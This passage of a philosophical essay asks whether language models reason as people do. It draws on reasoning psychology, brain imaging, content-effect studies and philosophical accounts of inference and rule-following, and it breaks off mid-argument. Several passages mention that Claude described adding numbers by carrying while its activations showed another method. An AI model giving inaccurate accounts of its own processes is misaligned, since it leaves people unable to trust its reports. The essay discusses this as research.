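The best-known evidence for this comes from Peter Wason's card task. People see four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule. In the early studies, most people chose the D and the 3, or just the D, and about 4% were right. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9% of students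 working alone solved a version of the task, compared with 75% of small groups.

Psychologists don't agree that the usual choice is a mistake. *Optimal data selection*, which defends the probabilistic approach, argues that the most common choices are rational ways, by a Bayesian standard, to gather evidence about a rule. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* summarises 16 theories of the task and argues that experiments have eliminated all but two. One of the two is the researchers' own, and defenders of the other dispute the analysis.

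### Twelve theories and a verdict

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird counted twelve theories of how people reason with syllogisms and called that number "a small disaster". They could test seven of them. Each pair of premises has nine possible answers (eight conclusions and "nothing follows"). They counted an answer as common if people gave it significantly more often than chance, which meant in at least 16% of trials. A good theory should predict the common answers and no others.

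| Theory | Central idea | Common answers predicted | Uncommon answers left out | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal models | People re-read and re-describe the premises | 63% | 90% | 84% |
| Conversion | People read "All A are B" as "All B are A" too | 44% | 93% | 83% |
| Mental models | People imagine individuals and may seek counterexamples | 95% | 74% | 78% |
| Atmosphere | "Some" or "not" in a premise carries over to the conclusion | 51% | 85% | 78% |
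| PSYCOP | People apply formal rules | 44% | 85% | 77% |
| Probability heuristics | People use shortcuts based on informativeness | 52% | 79% | 73% |
| Matching | The conclusion copies the more cautious premise | 59% | 74% | 71% |

They concluded that none of the existing theories is correct. Johnson-Laird had devised one of the seven, so the conclusion did not favor his own theory.

If anything, the last column overstates how well the theories did. The percentages imply that only about a fifth of the possible answers were common, so a theory that predicted no answer to any syllogism would have scored about 80% overall, better than five of the seven. The other two columns are more informative, and no theory does well on both.

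The same two psychologists later built a computer model, mReasoner, described in *Reasoning About Properties* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2021). It represents a small set of individuals, draws a quick conclusion, and sometimes searches for a counterexample. Four numbers control how many individuals it represents, how unusual they are, how often it searches, and how readily it weakens a conclusion that fails. With the best settings, its answers correlated with the pooled answers at 0.80.

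For 20 individual people, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, which accounts for about half of the variation in their answers. This is progress, since earlier theories explained little about individuals. But the researchers chose the settings that best fitted answers they already had, which is easier than predicting new ones. The program, mReasoner, also makes some mistakes that people don't. Told that Doran is not a soldier and that no soldiers are bakers, people often concluded that Doran is a baker. The program concluded that Doran is *not* a baker, which none of the participants did.

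Predicting one person's next answer is harder still. Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2020), in *Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research*, predicted the answers of each of 139 people from those of the other 138. Always guessing the most popular answer was right 45% of the time, and none of the seven theories from the meta-analysis did better. Programs like those that recommend films beat the theories, but they did not do significantly better than guessing the most popular answer. From simulations, Riesterer and colleagues estimated that close to half of the data was indistinguishable from random noise, but they warned that a mixture of many strategies could also look like noise.

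Some evidence supports the mixture. In *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026) reanalysed the answers of 100 people who had answered all 64 syllogisms twice, a week apart. People's answers in the second week resembled their own earlier answers more than they resembled other people's, so the differences between people are partly stable. The researchers sorted the participants into three groups, which got 67%, 38% and 30% of the problems right. They write that a general psychological theory "remains an open problem".

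So the second premise is true if "a good account" means an agreed description of the process, but psychologists do know useful things about reasoning. The six experiments in the meta-analysis, from Italy and the United States, gave closely matching results on which valid syllogisms are hard, and any theory of reasoning has to fit that pattern. Comparing a model with "how people reason" also requires choosing which people, since the best and worst groups in the 2026 study seem to approach the task differently.

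### What people report about their own reasoning

People's reports of how they reach their conclusions may not fill the gap. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that these reports are often wrong. In one of their own studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

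Choosing stockings involves little reasoning, but Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older problem-solving experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually brushed a cord to set it moving, and many solved the problem within a minute. Most of them didn't mention the hint when he asked how they had thought of the solution. One, a psychology professor, described an image of monkeys swinging through trees.

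Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an outsider would. This resembles Claude's claim to have carried the 1 when its activations showed no carrying. People can also describe their thinking correctly. Someone who talks through a long multiplication while doing it can report the intermediate numbers quite accurately. But most of the people who solved Maier's problem didn't mention the hint that had helped them, which is another reason not to conclude from a model's wrong description of its method that it didn't reason.

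### What brain recordings have settled

Brain imaging can show where activity increases when people reason, and this has answered at least one question that philosophers have long disputed, which is whether people reason in language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, scanned people while they judged arguments at two levels of difficulty. An easy argument might start from the rule that a large block is never yellow, add that this block is large, and conclude that it isn't yellow. In the hard version, people were told that the block is yellow and had to work backwards to the conclusion that it isn't large.

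The two versions of the first task have similar sentences, but one requires more logic. The brain areas that process language responded strongly to both, as expected when people read, but no more strongly to the harder version. Areas towards the front and top of the brain responded more to the harder version. In a second task, people had to guess the rule that turned one list of numbers into another. Activity rose slightly in the language areas and greatly in a network that is active in many kinds of demanding task.

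Kean and colleagues also tested two people with severe aphasia, whose brain damage had left them at or near chance on tests of grammar. Neither could reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet one worked out 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, about as well as other people, and both scored well above average for their age on a test of visual patterns. The researchers tested only two patients and couldn't give them the verbal arguments. Together with the scans, though, the results are good evidence that adults can reason logically without relying on the language areas.

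They don't show what people do instead. Kean and colleagues list imagined models, stored templates and rules applied to abstract symbols as still possible, so most of the disagreement about the artists and bakers syllogism remains. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* identifies a set of frontal areas that support this reasoning, separate from the language areas. Their location can count against a theory that predicts a different one, but the rival theories of the syllogism differ mainly over the procedure people use.

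These results don't imply that a system for processing language, such as a language model, can't reason as people do. They concern particular regions of the human brain, and a network trained on text may develop parts that do something other than process grammar. In *Language and Thought* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues that only AI systems trained extensively on language have become good at reasoning across many subjects, and that this makes a large role for language in human thought more plausible. His view is easier to reconcile with the results than it looks, because the patients had learned language long before their injuries, and Kean and colleagues leave open whether language helps children learn to reason.

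Better recordings might not close the gap either. In 2017, Jonas and Kording completely simulated a microchip with 3,510 transistors running three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, so they could record every transistor and disable any of them. Disabling any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of a similar number had no effect. A few transistors mattered to just one game. Each of these performs a small, general operation that the other games happened not to need, but a neuroscientist who found a brain cell with the same pattern might wrongly conclude that it was specific to Donkey Kong.

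Engineers can explain how the chip works, even though the recordings didn't. They know to look for registers and an adder, and they could test whether a group of transistors is an adder by changing its inputs. The successful experiments on language models also tested particular hypotheses, such as that Claude identifies Texas before it names Austin. Researchers can't replace "Texas" with "California" in a person's brain as they can in Claude, so they may already understand how Claude arrives at "Austin" better than they understand how a person does.

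### Comparing mistakes

Researchers have no agreed theory of human reasoning, but they have compared people and language models directly. These comparisons usually start from the finding that people are more willing to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion. For example, many people accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", although the argument is invalid, since cows also need water and are not flowers. Psychologists call this a content effect because the argument's content influences people's judgment, while its validity depends only on its form.

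*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found the same tendency in language models. The similarity extended to individual syllogisms. After controlling for whether logic and belief agreed, the models' success rate was about five percentage points higher where people's was ten points higher. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists later studies with similar findings, including one that extended them to many other rules of inference.

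The effect was still a live concern in 2026, when researchers held a competition to reduce it. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the test, which had 960 syllogisms, some with believable conclusions and some without. The score was

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\ln(1+\text{content effect})}.$$

A system with 90% accuracy would score 90 with no content effect, but only about 32 with a content effect of 5. This evidence comes largely from older models, and the models now proving theorems may not be as affected by how believable the content is.

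When a model makes the same mistake as people, that is weaker evidence of a shared process than it may seem. Models learn from human writing, so they could pick up people's mistakes without the process that causes them. Research on people also shows that the same bias can arise in different ways. Suppose people accept 90% of valid arguments and 70% of invalid ones when the conclusion is believable, but 60% and 30% when it isn't. The gap in acceptance between valid and invalid arguments grows from 20 points to 30, so disbelief appears to make people more logical.

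On a standard statistical model, however, each argument strikes people as more or less convincing, and they accept those above some threshold. How well they tell valid from invalid is then

$$d' = z(\text{valid accepted}) - z(\text{invalid accepted}),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve. In the example, $d'$ is 0.76 for believable conclusions and 0.78 for unbelievable ones, which is practically the same. People have only become more reluctant to say yes. Using a refined version of this measure, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* pooled many experiments and found that believability made no difference to how well people separate valid arguments from invalid ones. That is awkward for the idea that people search harder for counterexamples when they dislike a conclusion, because a harder search should make them better at it.

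Researchers can ask the same question about a language model, and they can also examine its internal workings. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2025) traced the parts of language models that handle syllogisms and found mechanisms that work regardless of content but are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world. Researchers could compare these findings with a theory of human belief bias, but psychologists have not agreed on one.

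Reasoning like people is also different from reasoning well. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) compared Google's PaLM 2 models with 139 people and included an imaginary reasoner that always picks a valid answer. The imaginary reasoner's answers correlated rather poorly with people's because it made none of their mistakes. A language model that became perfect at syllogisms would also become less like the average person, but that wouldn't mean it had stopped reasoning.

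### What is left of the argument

These comparisons cast doubt on the first premise, that we need an account of how people reason before we can compare anything with human reasoning. Fahrenheit published his temperature scale in 1724, more than a century before physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. People could tell that one bath was hotter than another without knowing what heat was. Similarly, researchers can find out whether the same conclusions mislead both a model and a person.

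The comparison with temperature is limited. Early thermometers gave slightly different readings, but they mostly agreed about which of two baths was hotter. Tests of reasoning don't agree on rankings in this way, since the imaginary perfect reasoner ranks first for accuracy but low for resemblance to people. Measuring the same effect in two systems also doesn't establish that the same process produced it. Two baths can be the same temperature even if a fire heated one and the sun heated the other.

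Comparing processes doesn't require a complete theory either, because we can compare just one part. Schools teach people to add on paper by carrying, and Claude adds 36 and 59 differently. But someone adding in their head might compute 36 + 60 and subtract 1, so differing from one human method doesn't mean differing from all of them. Conversely, a person and a model may both identify Texas before answering Austin and have little else in common. Whether that shared step is enough for the model to count as reasoning depends on what one thinks reasoning requires.

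The argument counts equally against people who deny that models reason as we do, often on the grounds that a model only matches patterns while a person follows the logic. The atmosphere and matching theories explain people's answers to syllogisms by surface features of the premises, and Chater and Oaksford's shortcuts need no logic either. These theories are incomplete, and people can find counterexamples when they try. But if a theory of this kind is right about most people most of the time, then "only matches patterns" also describes much of what we ordinarily call human reasoning. A sceptic who relies on the contrast therefore has to show that people do follow the logic.

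One could also give up the comparison with people, as Block did for intelligence with his Martians. If different kinds of mind can reason in different ways, a model reasons if it meets the conditions for reasoning, whether or not it resembles people. Philosophers who propose such conditions usually focus more on what makes a step count as an inference than on how often people get syllogisms right.

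Still, people are the only agreed example of a system that reasons, so any proposed condition for reasoning must be one that people meet. We can reject a condition like "never swayed by content" or "always able to explain its method correctly" because it is easy to check that people fail it. A condition on the inner process is much harder to check because we don't know enough about how people reason. Suppose someone proposes that a system reasons only if it applies general rules to abstract symbols, and shows from the activations that a language model doesn't. If the mental model theory is right, people may not do so either, and the condition would be too strict. Until psychologists know which theory is right, the condition can remain in doubt even if the measurement of the model is perfectly accurate.

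The argument is strongest against claims that a model's whole process is the same as a person's, or fundamentally different. Bubeck made such a claim when he described OpenAI's model as reasoning the way a human would, if he was describing the mechanism. Nobody can currently support that claim by examining activations, because there is no agreed human mechanism to look for. Researchers can support narrower claims, such as that models and people both compute an intermediate result or that both are swayed by believable conclusions, and they have already supported several.

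## What philosophical accounts of reasoning ask of a mechanism

Philosophers have proposed conditions that any reasoner must meet, whether person, animal or machine. They disagree about how much of reasoning happens inside the reasoner, and therefore about how much anyone could learn from a language model's activations.

In the Dallas example, people with very different accounts of reasoning can accept that Claude 3.5 Haiku used an intermediate result, Texas, to reach "Austin", and still disagree about whether it reasoned.

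### Reasoning as a causal role

Functionalists think mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of, just as a can opener is anything that opens cans. On this view, the belief that it is raining is whatever state is normally caused by rain and normally leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. Reasoning is then a particular kind of transition between such states, so researchers can look for it in a network as well as in a brain.

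In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein collect the conditions that philosophical theories place on mental representation and look for experiments on language models that test each one. A representation should carry information about something and affect what the system does. Some theories add that its effects should follow the patterns of ordinary reasoning, that its structure should mirror what it represents, as a map's does, or that it should have arisen through a selection process, such as evolution.

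Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers used probes to determine from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to change the colour of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world. They leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act.

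When an intervention alters a representation, the resulting change in behaviour has to fit the representation's content. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto isn't using it as a map. Similarly, damaging Claude's "Texas" features could spoil its answer for reasons unrelated to what they represent, but swapping them for the "California" features made Claude answer with California's capital.

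Measuring activations cannot test the condition about selection. Suppose a faulty machine, by chance, wrote weights identical to Claude's onto a disk. The two sets of weights would produce the same activations on every prompt, but only Claude's would have come from training. To tell them apart, one would have to look at the records of how each was produced.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) summarises four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for belief. An internal state should usually be true when one would expect the system to be right, and it should fit logically with the system's other beliefs. The same method should decode the state across subjects, and the system should use it to produce its output. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested existing probes for truth, the probes did worse than chance on negated statements such as "Paris is not in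 France".

Later work, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe, suggests how this could happen. It found two directions related to truth, one general and one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $g$ and $q$ be the two directions. In the simplest case, an ordinary statement adds $\tau(g+q)$ to the activations and a negated one adds $\tau(g-q)$. A probe that has seen only ordinary statements learns the direction $g+q$. Its score for a negated statement is then

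$$(g+q)\cdot\tau(g-q) = \tau\left(\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert q\rVert^2\right).$$

If $q$ is longer than $g$, the score has the wrong sign, and the probe labels every true negation false. A better probe can fix this, so functionalists can expect more measurement to solve this sort of problem.

Accounts of reasoning also have to say which transitions between representations count as reasoning. Nicholas Shea distinguishes transitions that depend on particular contents, such as producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", from procedures that work the same way whatever the content. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum set stricter conditions for what they call a bare inferential transition. The representations must have parts arranged like those of a sentence, and a rule built into the system must take it from one representation to the next because of that arrangement. Cameron Buckner's account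 is less demanding. Some lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to hunt because it can't kick there. Buckner counts it as an inference when a lioness recognises such a situation by its similarity to earlier ones and attacks.

Whether the Dallas example counts as reasoning depends on the account. The link from Dallas to Texas concerns one particular city, but Claude combines the state with "capital" in the same way for Oakland and California, so the example partly fits both sides of Shea's distinction. It probably meets Buckner's condition. The experiment doesn't show that the features have the structure of a sentence, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would need more evidence.

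Researchers have found closer matches in small models. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that Wu and colleagues trained to follow chains of assignments in short programs. If a program sets *a* to 7, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, the model has to work out that *c* is 7. The model first relied on shallow shortcuts, then developed a general mechanism that passes information between positions regardless of the variables and values. Millière and Buckner think it is still open whether this is a bare inferential transition, partly because nobody has established that the representations have the right format.

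Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they only associate ideas. They distinguish association from inference by what can change the transition from one thought to the next. Someone who got sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will still feel ill at its smell after learning that poison was to blame. Only new experiences weaken the link, whereas an inference should respond to reasons. They compare further training on text to the fading of an association when two things stop occurring together, and training on human ratings to the use of punishment to change an association.

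They admit that chatting with a model is harder to classify but deny that it gives the model reasons. This seems the weakest part of the argument. A current model told that the Dallas in question is in Oregon will answer "Salem" with no further training. One could object that the message changed only the input and left the model's link between Dallas and Texas intact, but telling a person about Dallas, Oregon, leaves that link intact too.

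### Belief, acceptance and the need for behaviour

Friedman and Duede object to the functional method as researchers now practise it. They distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. Throughout a trial, a barrister may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. This acceptance guides action, applies to many subjects and has to be fairly consistent, so it would pass much the same tests as a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by varying the context. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same when the stakes change, while what people accept depends on what they are trying to do.

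Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to settle whether a language model reasons, and that researchers should start from behaviour in many different settings. They borrow an example from neuroscience. Certain fish produce a weak electric field and find objects by the distortions in it. Experimenters studied the fish's responses to signals applied across the whole body. They realised that prey cause much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they tried those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

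The objection is right that a probe that predicts labels on one dataset can't distinguish belief from acceptance, but researchers can run the same probe in many contexts. They could ask a model whether a bridge will hold a lorry, then make the consequences of a mistake worse without adding any evidence. If the internal state that represents "the bridge will hold" weakened, that would suggest acceptance. The fish example also supports using both kinds of evidence, because the experimenters used behaviour to decide where to look, but the mechanism was inside the fish. Friedman and Duede allow for using both, though they expect studies of mechanism to be the smaller part of the work.

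### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Someone who thinks "it rained last night" may then think "so the streets are wet", or may remember a holiday in Wales. In both cases one thought causes another, but only the first is an inference. The philosopher Paul Boghossian explains the difference with the taking condition. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Hlobil quotes this condition in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, then rejects the accounts built on it.

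The condition helps explain why we blame people for bad inferences and not for stray memories. It also sets a high standard for language models. If models have no beliefs, they have nothing to take as a premise. If they do have beliefs, researchers would have to find a further state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion, then alter that state and show that the model stops drawing the conclusion while it still represents the premises. The features that Lindsey and colleagues named for the Dallas prompt represent places and words to output, and none of them represents the thought that the premises support the answer.

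It is unclear whether people meet the standard either. Lewis Carroll set out the difficulty in 1895, in a short dialogue called *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept Z, that the two sides are equal. The Tortoise asks why anyone who accepts A and B has to accept Z. Achilles adds a premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and asks why anyone who accepts A, B and C has to accept Z, so Achilles adds D, and then E. When the narrator comes back months later, they have written a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

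Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means having a further belief, C, that A and B support Z. The taking condition then requires the thinker to take A, B and C together to support Z, which means having another belief, and so on without end, so nobody could finish an inference. Since people do make inferences, taking can't be a further belief of this kind.

A theorem-proving program avoids the regress because it keeps its premises in a list and has separate code that acts on the list. Whenever the list contains "P" and "if P then Q", the code adds "Q". That rule could also be written into the list as a premise, but without the code, "Q" would never be added. At some point a reasoner has to make the step without a premise that licenses it.

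Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that a rule built into the mind can do most of what taking was supposed to do. If they are right, researchers who track activations have something to look for, and the account comes close to the functional one. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues for dropping the condition altogether because it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily gain by inference. Boghossian has since described quick, effortless inferences in which the thinker seems to have no taking state, though an adult could form one.

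Philosophers who think that taking premises to support a conclusion is more than following a built-in rule face Carroll's problem again when they look at a mechanism. If researchers found a feature for "these premises support this conclusion" and showed that a model draws conclusions only when it is active, a sceptic could still ask whether the model appreciates the support or whether the feature is just another cause. Finding a second feature that represents the first one's relevance would raise the same question. The question would also arise for neurons, so it can't be a reason to treat models differently from people.

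### Plus and quus

If a reasoner has to follow a rule, there must be some fact about which rule it follows. In 1982 Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, argued that such facts are surprisingly hard to find. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

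$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus. You might say that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of stones, combining them and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant *quount*, which is like counting except that a combined heap comes to 5 if either original heap had 57 or more stones. You are presumably sure that you meant plus, but the sceptic asks what fact about you makes that true.

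Logical rules have the same problem. An altered version of "from P and if P then Q, infer Q" could apply only to arguments of fewer than 57 words, and someone who had met only short arguments would have made inferences that fit both versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes Boghossian's observation that the sceptic's arguments apply to anything with content, mental or not. They therefore apply to a neural network.

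Researchers can at least look inside a network. A record of its past activations can't show whether it computes plus or quus, because the record covers only sums the network has already done. The weights are much more useful, because anyone who has them can run the network on 68 + 57. If it answers 125, it doesn't compute quus. A researcher who understood the circuit could also check whether any part of it compares the inputs with 57. The weights therefore settle whether the network computes plus or quus, and likewise for any other function that differs from plus on sums the network can do.

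This is a version of the most popular reply to Kripke, that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum, even for numbers one has never met. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* groups Kripke's objections to this reply under finitude, systematic errors and normativity, and all three apply to networks.

A model's dispositions are finite because it can read only so much text. Some numbers are therefore too long for it to add, and countless functions agree with plus on all the shorter ones. What a transformer would do with longer text depends on how engineers choose to represent positions it has never used. If they choose the representation that makes it add correctly, they have assumed that it was following plus.

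People are also disposed to make mistakes. A pupil who always forgets to carry is disposed to say that 68 + 57 is 115. If the pupil's dispositions fix the rule they are following, then 115 is correct by that rule, and the pupil never makes a mistake. The last objection is that a disposition concerns what someone *will* say, while meaning addition by "plus" has consequences for what they *should* say.

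The problem of mistakes comes up in experiments. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested models on addition and found that they were almost perfect up to the longest numbers in their training, but that their accuracy collapsed beyond that. They argue that a model that had learned the rule should extend it to longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually as memory or precision ran out. On this view, the models learned regularities that hold only within their training range.

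Looking at the circuit could improve on that inference. Two networks might begin to fail at addition at the same number length, but for different reasons. One might have a general procedure for carrying that fails when it mixes up the positions of the digits, while the other might have a separate set of tricks for each length. It would be natural to say that the first adds but makes errors, and that the second never learned to add in general. Activations can therefore give a reason to prefer one description even when the outputs are the same.

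Kripke would ask what makes the first network's failure an *error*. He pointed out that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. If a wire melts and an adding machine gives 5 for large numbers, it is a broken adder. But someone who wanted a quus machine could have built an identical one on purpose, and it would be working correctly. Inspecting the wires would not show which machine was broken. For a language model, the intention might come from its developers or users, but it isn't in the activations.

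Kripke was asking about rules that one can break. This sense of "rule" is easy to confuse with the one in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), which calls a mechanism rule-governed if its outputs depend non-randomly on its inputs and internal states. Every neural network follows rules in this second sense, and so does the machine with the melted wire.

How much this matters for reasoning depends on whether Kripke was right to reject dispositional accounts of rule-following. In his 1989 survey, *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian called that step much more controversial than the rest of the argument. Kripke's own answer was that a community decides which uses of a rule are correct, by accepting some answers and correcting others. Barman and colleagues think this separates people from models, because other speakers go on correcting a person, while a model under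 test is only checked against a fixed list of answers. That is true of the test, but users also correct models in conversation, and human ratings shape them in training, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

### Patterns that predict

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett treated beliefs as patterns that help us predict what someone will do. He didn't think that a belief has to correspond to any particular item in the brain. For example, when you attack a chess computer's queen, you expect the computer to move her because it "wants" to keep her. You can make this prediction without knowing anything about the computer's circuits.

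*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* explains that Dennett used compression to say what makes a pattern real. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short description, while a million random digits have none much shorter than the full list. If attributing a few beliefs and goals to a system summarises much of its behaviour, those attributions capture a real pattern in the behaviour, even if some of the predictions fail.

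On Dennett's account, a language model reasons if treating it as a reasoner predicts its behaviour well and with little effort. People who disagree about models can test their descriptions this way. In 2025, someone who thought that models retrieve patterns from their training text would have predicted well which puzzles they failed, but would have had little reason to expect them to prove long-open conjectures a year later. Someone who treated them as reasoners would have expected more from them in mathematics and would have been surprised by some of the puzzle failures. Dennett could allow that each description captures a real pattern. If two descriptions predicted everything equally well, he would deny that any deeper fact makes one of them true.

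Millhouse (2021) proposes that a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. A few lines of code can translate a calculator's voltages into numbers, and the same lines work however many sums it does. For Putnam's rock, which supposedly runs any simple program, the translation has to list each of the rock's states separately, so it gets longer with every step. This gives researchers a principled reason to prefer simple translations when they match a network's activations to an algorithm.

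Goedecke takes a similar view of the features that researchers find in models. He suggests that they exist only to the extent that they are useful for prediction, and he thinks people should be more willing to talk about a model's beliefs and personality for the same reason.

The usual worry about interpretive accounts is that they make the inner process irrelevant. An observer who treated Block's lookup machine as a reasoner would predict its conversation perfectly, so by this test alone the machine would reason. People who are sure that it has no intelligence will want to add a condition about how it works, which returns them to a functional account. The worry matters less in practice, because no such machine could physically exist.

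### Answering for what one says

Wilfrid Sellars argued that when we say someone *knows* something, we place them in the "space of reasons," among people who can justify what they say and can be asked to. We aren't describing what is going on in their head. A parrot may say "red" at the sight of something red as reliably as a child does, but the child is also learning that red things aren't green, and that "it's dark in here" is a reason to look again.

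Robert Brandom developed this into a theory of language, which *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies to language models. To assert something is to take on a commitment. If Ana says that a meeting is on Tuesday, she is committed to the meeting not being on Wednesday, and Ben can ask how she knows. If she has checked the calendar, she is entitled to her claim. If Ben shows her that the meeting is on the calendar for Wednesday, she has to withdraw the claim. Each keeps track of what the other is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

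The inference from "Leeds is north of London" to "London is south of Leeds" is good because of what "north" and "south" mean, and it needs no extra premise. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) explains that Brandom calls such inferences material and treats formal logic as derived from them. On this account, a researcher who searched a model for logical rules, found none and concluded that it doesn't reason would be looking for the wrong thing.

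Measuring activations cannot show that a system has commitments, just as examining the ink cannot show that a signature is binding. But the ink can show that a signature is forged, and activations can similarly show that a system's explanation of what it did is wrong. When Claude explained that it had added two numbers by carrying, its activations showed that it had used another method. If the reasons a system gives regularly have nothing to do with what it does, there is less point in asking it for reasons.

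*Asymmetric Communication* concludes that language models contribute to communication without taking part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. This seems too quick as a claim about behaviour, since models defend their statements and withdraw them when a user finds a mistake. But they lack part of the social side of this practice. If Ana is careless about dates, her colleagues will stop relying on her, and she will mind. A model that withdraws a false claim may repeat it to the next user, and nobody expects it to apologise to the first user.

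That could change without any change in the models. Friedman and Duede discuss mindshaping, the view that we attribute beliefs and intentions partly to regulate each other. A parent who tells a child "you know that hurts" is teaching the child to act like someone who knows it. People might come to treat models this way and hold them to what they say. For Brandom, whether a model reasons would then depend partly on how well it could take part in that practice, which experiments can test, and partly on whether people let it.

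### Shanahan on mimicry and trust

Writers on language models usually combine several of these ideas. Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is an influential early example, written when models reasoned step by step mainly because users prompted them to. Shanahan thought that a simple chatbot has no beliefs in the full sense, because it can't check its words against the world, but he found the question of reasoning "harder to settle". If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. One can see this without knowing what the words mean or whether Gilfred exists, so a model's lack of contact with the world is no objection to its logic.

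Shanahan's doubt was about how a prompted model produces good arguments, which he said it does by imitating those in its training text or in the prompt. We can trust a theorem-proving program because the causal structure of its steps mirrors the logic of the problem. Shanahan wrote that we would have to reverse engineer a language model and find a mechanism of that kind before we could fully trust its arguments. Until then, he thought people should be careful about calling what it does reasoning.

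This clearly states what activation tracking could contribute, but it conflates whether a model reasons with whether we can trust its arguments. We can't fully trust most people's arguments, yet we don't deny that they reason. Trust also depends less on the mechanism than it used to. When the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct even if the model found it in a thoroughly illogical way, though that would be interesting for the study of reasoning.

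In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies having meant that language models are *just* next-word predictors, as some readers had thought. He explains that he never intended "really" and "literally" to carry metaphysical weight, and that the question is when a word is appropriate. In his view, "belief" normally applies to creatures that can go and check whether a pot is full of water. The word fits a bare model badly, a chatbot somewhat better, and a system with a camera, tools and a body better still. Shanahan does not discuss reasoning further in the note.

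### Does being a Markov process rule out reasoning?

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025), Bertram Højer of the IT University of Copenhagen collects definitions of reasoning and argues that they don't fit what transformers compute. Most of them define reasoning as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. Højer thinks researchers have come to use "reasoning" for a format of output without asking whether any logical process produces it.

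In this argument, a language model is a Markov process, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one. Snakes and ladders is an example, since your next square depends on where you are and what you roll, not on how you got there. For a language model, the state is the text it can currently read, $x$, and the model assigns a probability $\kappa(y \mid x)$ to each possible next token $y$. The number of states is finite, but a model with a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss-120b's and a limit of only 1,000 tokens would have about $10^{5303}$ of them.

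Højer then describes what logical behaviour would look like in such a process. If $t$ rewords a text without changing its logic, the model's predictions should hardly change, and if $y$ follows from $x$ by a logical rule, the model should almost certainly produce it:

$$d\big(\kappa(\cdot\mid x),\,\kappa(\cdot\mid t(x))\big)\le\epsilon, \qquad \kappa(y\mid x)\ge 1-\delta.$$

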